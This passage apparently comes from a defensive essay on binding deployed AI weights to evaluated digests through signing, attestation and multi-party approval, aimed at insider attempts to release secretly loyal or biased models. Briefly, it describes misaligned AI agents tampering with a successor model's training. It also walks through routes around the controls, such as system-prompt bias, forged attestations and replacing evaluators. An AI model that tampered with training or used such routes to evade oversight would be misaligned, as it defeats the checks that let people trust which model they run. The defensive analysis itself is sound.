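| withhold evaluation records | servers require a record from every named evaluator | a log of tests started | 1, then 2 | the developer's own tests |
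| use an emergency exception | exceptions cover only evaluated digests | alerts and expiry times | 1, then 3 | old versions with known flaws |

An insider will choose the easiest route, so the route that needs the fewest people matters most. Suppose, as in the threshold-signing example, that each person independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. A swap that needs three people succeeds with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But if one administrator can still change the key rules alone, the overall risk is 5.01%. Requiring a second administrator for rule changes reduces it to 0.26%, while adding a fourth approver for new weights reduces it only to 5.00%.

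The real number of conspirators can be lower than the table suggests. An administrator who can reset both signers' accounts can sign as either of them, so at least the evaluator's account should be on a system the developer doesn't run. Some of the people involved may also be deceived rather than corrupt, as RAND warns.

Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research. A misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. If AI agents also review releases, a second approval from a copy of the same model adds little protection, because whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

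### One swap at two organisations

Suppose evaluators have tested version 8 of a model, whose root digest is 8f2c. A release engineer wants users to get a retrained copy, with digest a71d, that quietly favours one company's products.

At company A, one engineer signs releases alone. At company B, the training job signs the checkpoint when training ends, an outside evaluator keeps the digest of the model it tested, and the servers run only that model.

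| Stage | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| end of training | nobody records a digest | the training job signs 8f2c |
| evaluation | the report names "version 8" | the evaluator signs a record of 8f2c |
| release | the engineer signs a71d | the engineer signs a71d |
| loading | the servers accept the signature | the servers find no record of a71d and refuse it |
| customers | get a71d with a valid signature | stay on version 7 |
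| evidence | an ordinary-looking log entry | a refusal, and a signature on an untested model |

At company A, hardware attestation doesn't help if the same engineer publishes the reference values, because the servers correctly report the digest a71d, which is what customers expect. The evaluators could expose the swap if they had kept a copy of the files and thought to compare digests. Otherwise, people could detect it only from the model's answers.

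Encrypting the weights alone wouldn't have protected company B, because the engineer already has the altered weights in readable form and could load them on a server that doesn't require a key. Company B's servers have to check the digest themselves, and its router has to send questions only to servers whose attestation shows that they do. People other than the engineer must control that software, or the engineer could install a version without the check.

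The engineer at company B could still submit a71d to the evaluator as version 8.1. The evaluator might catch the bias if it tests product recommendations, but not if it tests only for help with cyberattacks. Altering the model before the training job signs it requires access to the training run, and changing the servers' rules requires both administrators and the evaluator. The engineer's best option is probably to write the bias into the system prompt, which works if company B's record covers only the weights.

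This protection causes delays and false alarms for Company B. If its staff compress the model after the evaluation, for instance, the servers refuse a legitimate release. Most refusals will probably have causes like this, and staff who get used to overriding them may one day override one that is justified. Company B should therefore make such changes before the evaluation and find the cause of every remaining mismatch.

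### Whether binding matters against senior insiders

Executives can change the rules that stopped company B's engineer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies company leaders and states as the greatest concern, partly because senior staff have direct access to training infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can present unusual access as a business need. A chief executive could replace the evaluator, appoint new signers and order a different server policy through ordinary management decisions.

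An executive might not even have to do that, because they could have the loyalty trained into version 9 under a respectable description before anyone records a digest. Banerjee and Aarne observe that human organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. The evaluator, unable to find the loyalty, would approve the model, and company B's controls would then ensure that every user got it. Binding may therefore do harm by giving a compromised model a clean record. Evidence in a log is also useless if the insider gains enough power to ignore whoever reads it, which is the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

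Binding still makes a secret swap much harder to organise. At company A, an executive needs one obedient engineer and a few minutes. At company B, the executive must direct signers and administrators, then deal with an outside evaluator. Any of these people could refuse or tell someone, and those who agree leave their signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly says that attackers in general must compromise several parties to hide their involvement.

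Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about concentrated power. Executives at all three companies found enough employees to go along with them for years. But former employees helped expose Theranos, and outside researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Still, a model could do a great deal of harm in the time it took to expose these frauds.

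An insider also needs to recruit fewer people as AI takes over their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let leaders do without the human cooperation that has limited them. If AI agents package, review and sign the models, an executive who controls the agents needs to persuade few employees.

Binding therefore seems worthwhile against executives only if they can't overrule at least one of the required parties. An evaluator that the chief executive can dismiss overnight doesn't meet this condition. A waiting period would help. For example, any change of evaluator, signers or server policy could be reported immediately to the old evaluator and in a public log, but take effect only after 14 days. People would then have two weeks to object, so a control that would otherwise only reveal the change could prevent it. RAND includes an enforced delay for review among its level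 4 measures against theft. Returning to an already evaluated model could be exempt, so that the delay doesn't prolong outages.

An executive could order engineers to remove the delay from the software, but this would change the servers' measurements, and customers who checked them would notice. That protection fails if the company forges its attestations. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that internally generated attestations are probably not enough on their own when a state-level adversary controls the data centre. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use. These show only roughly what the machines are doing and would be unlikely to distinguish version 8 from a retrained copy.

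Signing and attestation don't remove a loyalty that was already in the model when the evaluator tested it. To guard against that, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have employees use each system to check the others' work. An executive who had corrupted one company's model would then have to corrupt its competitors' models too.
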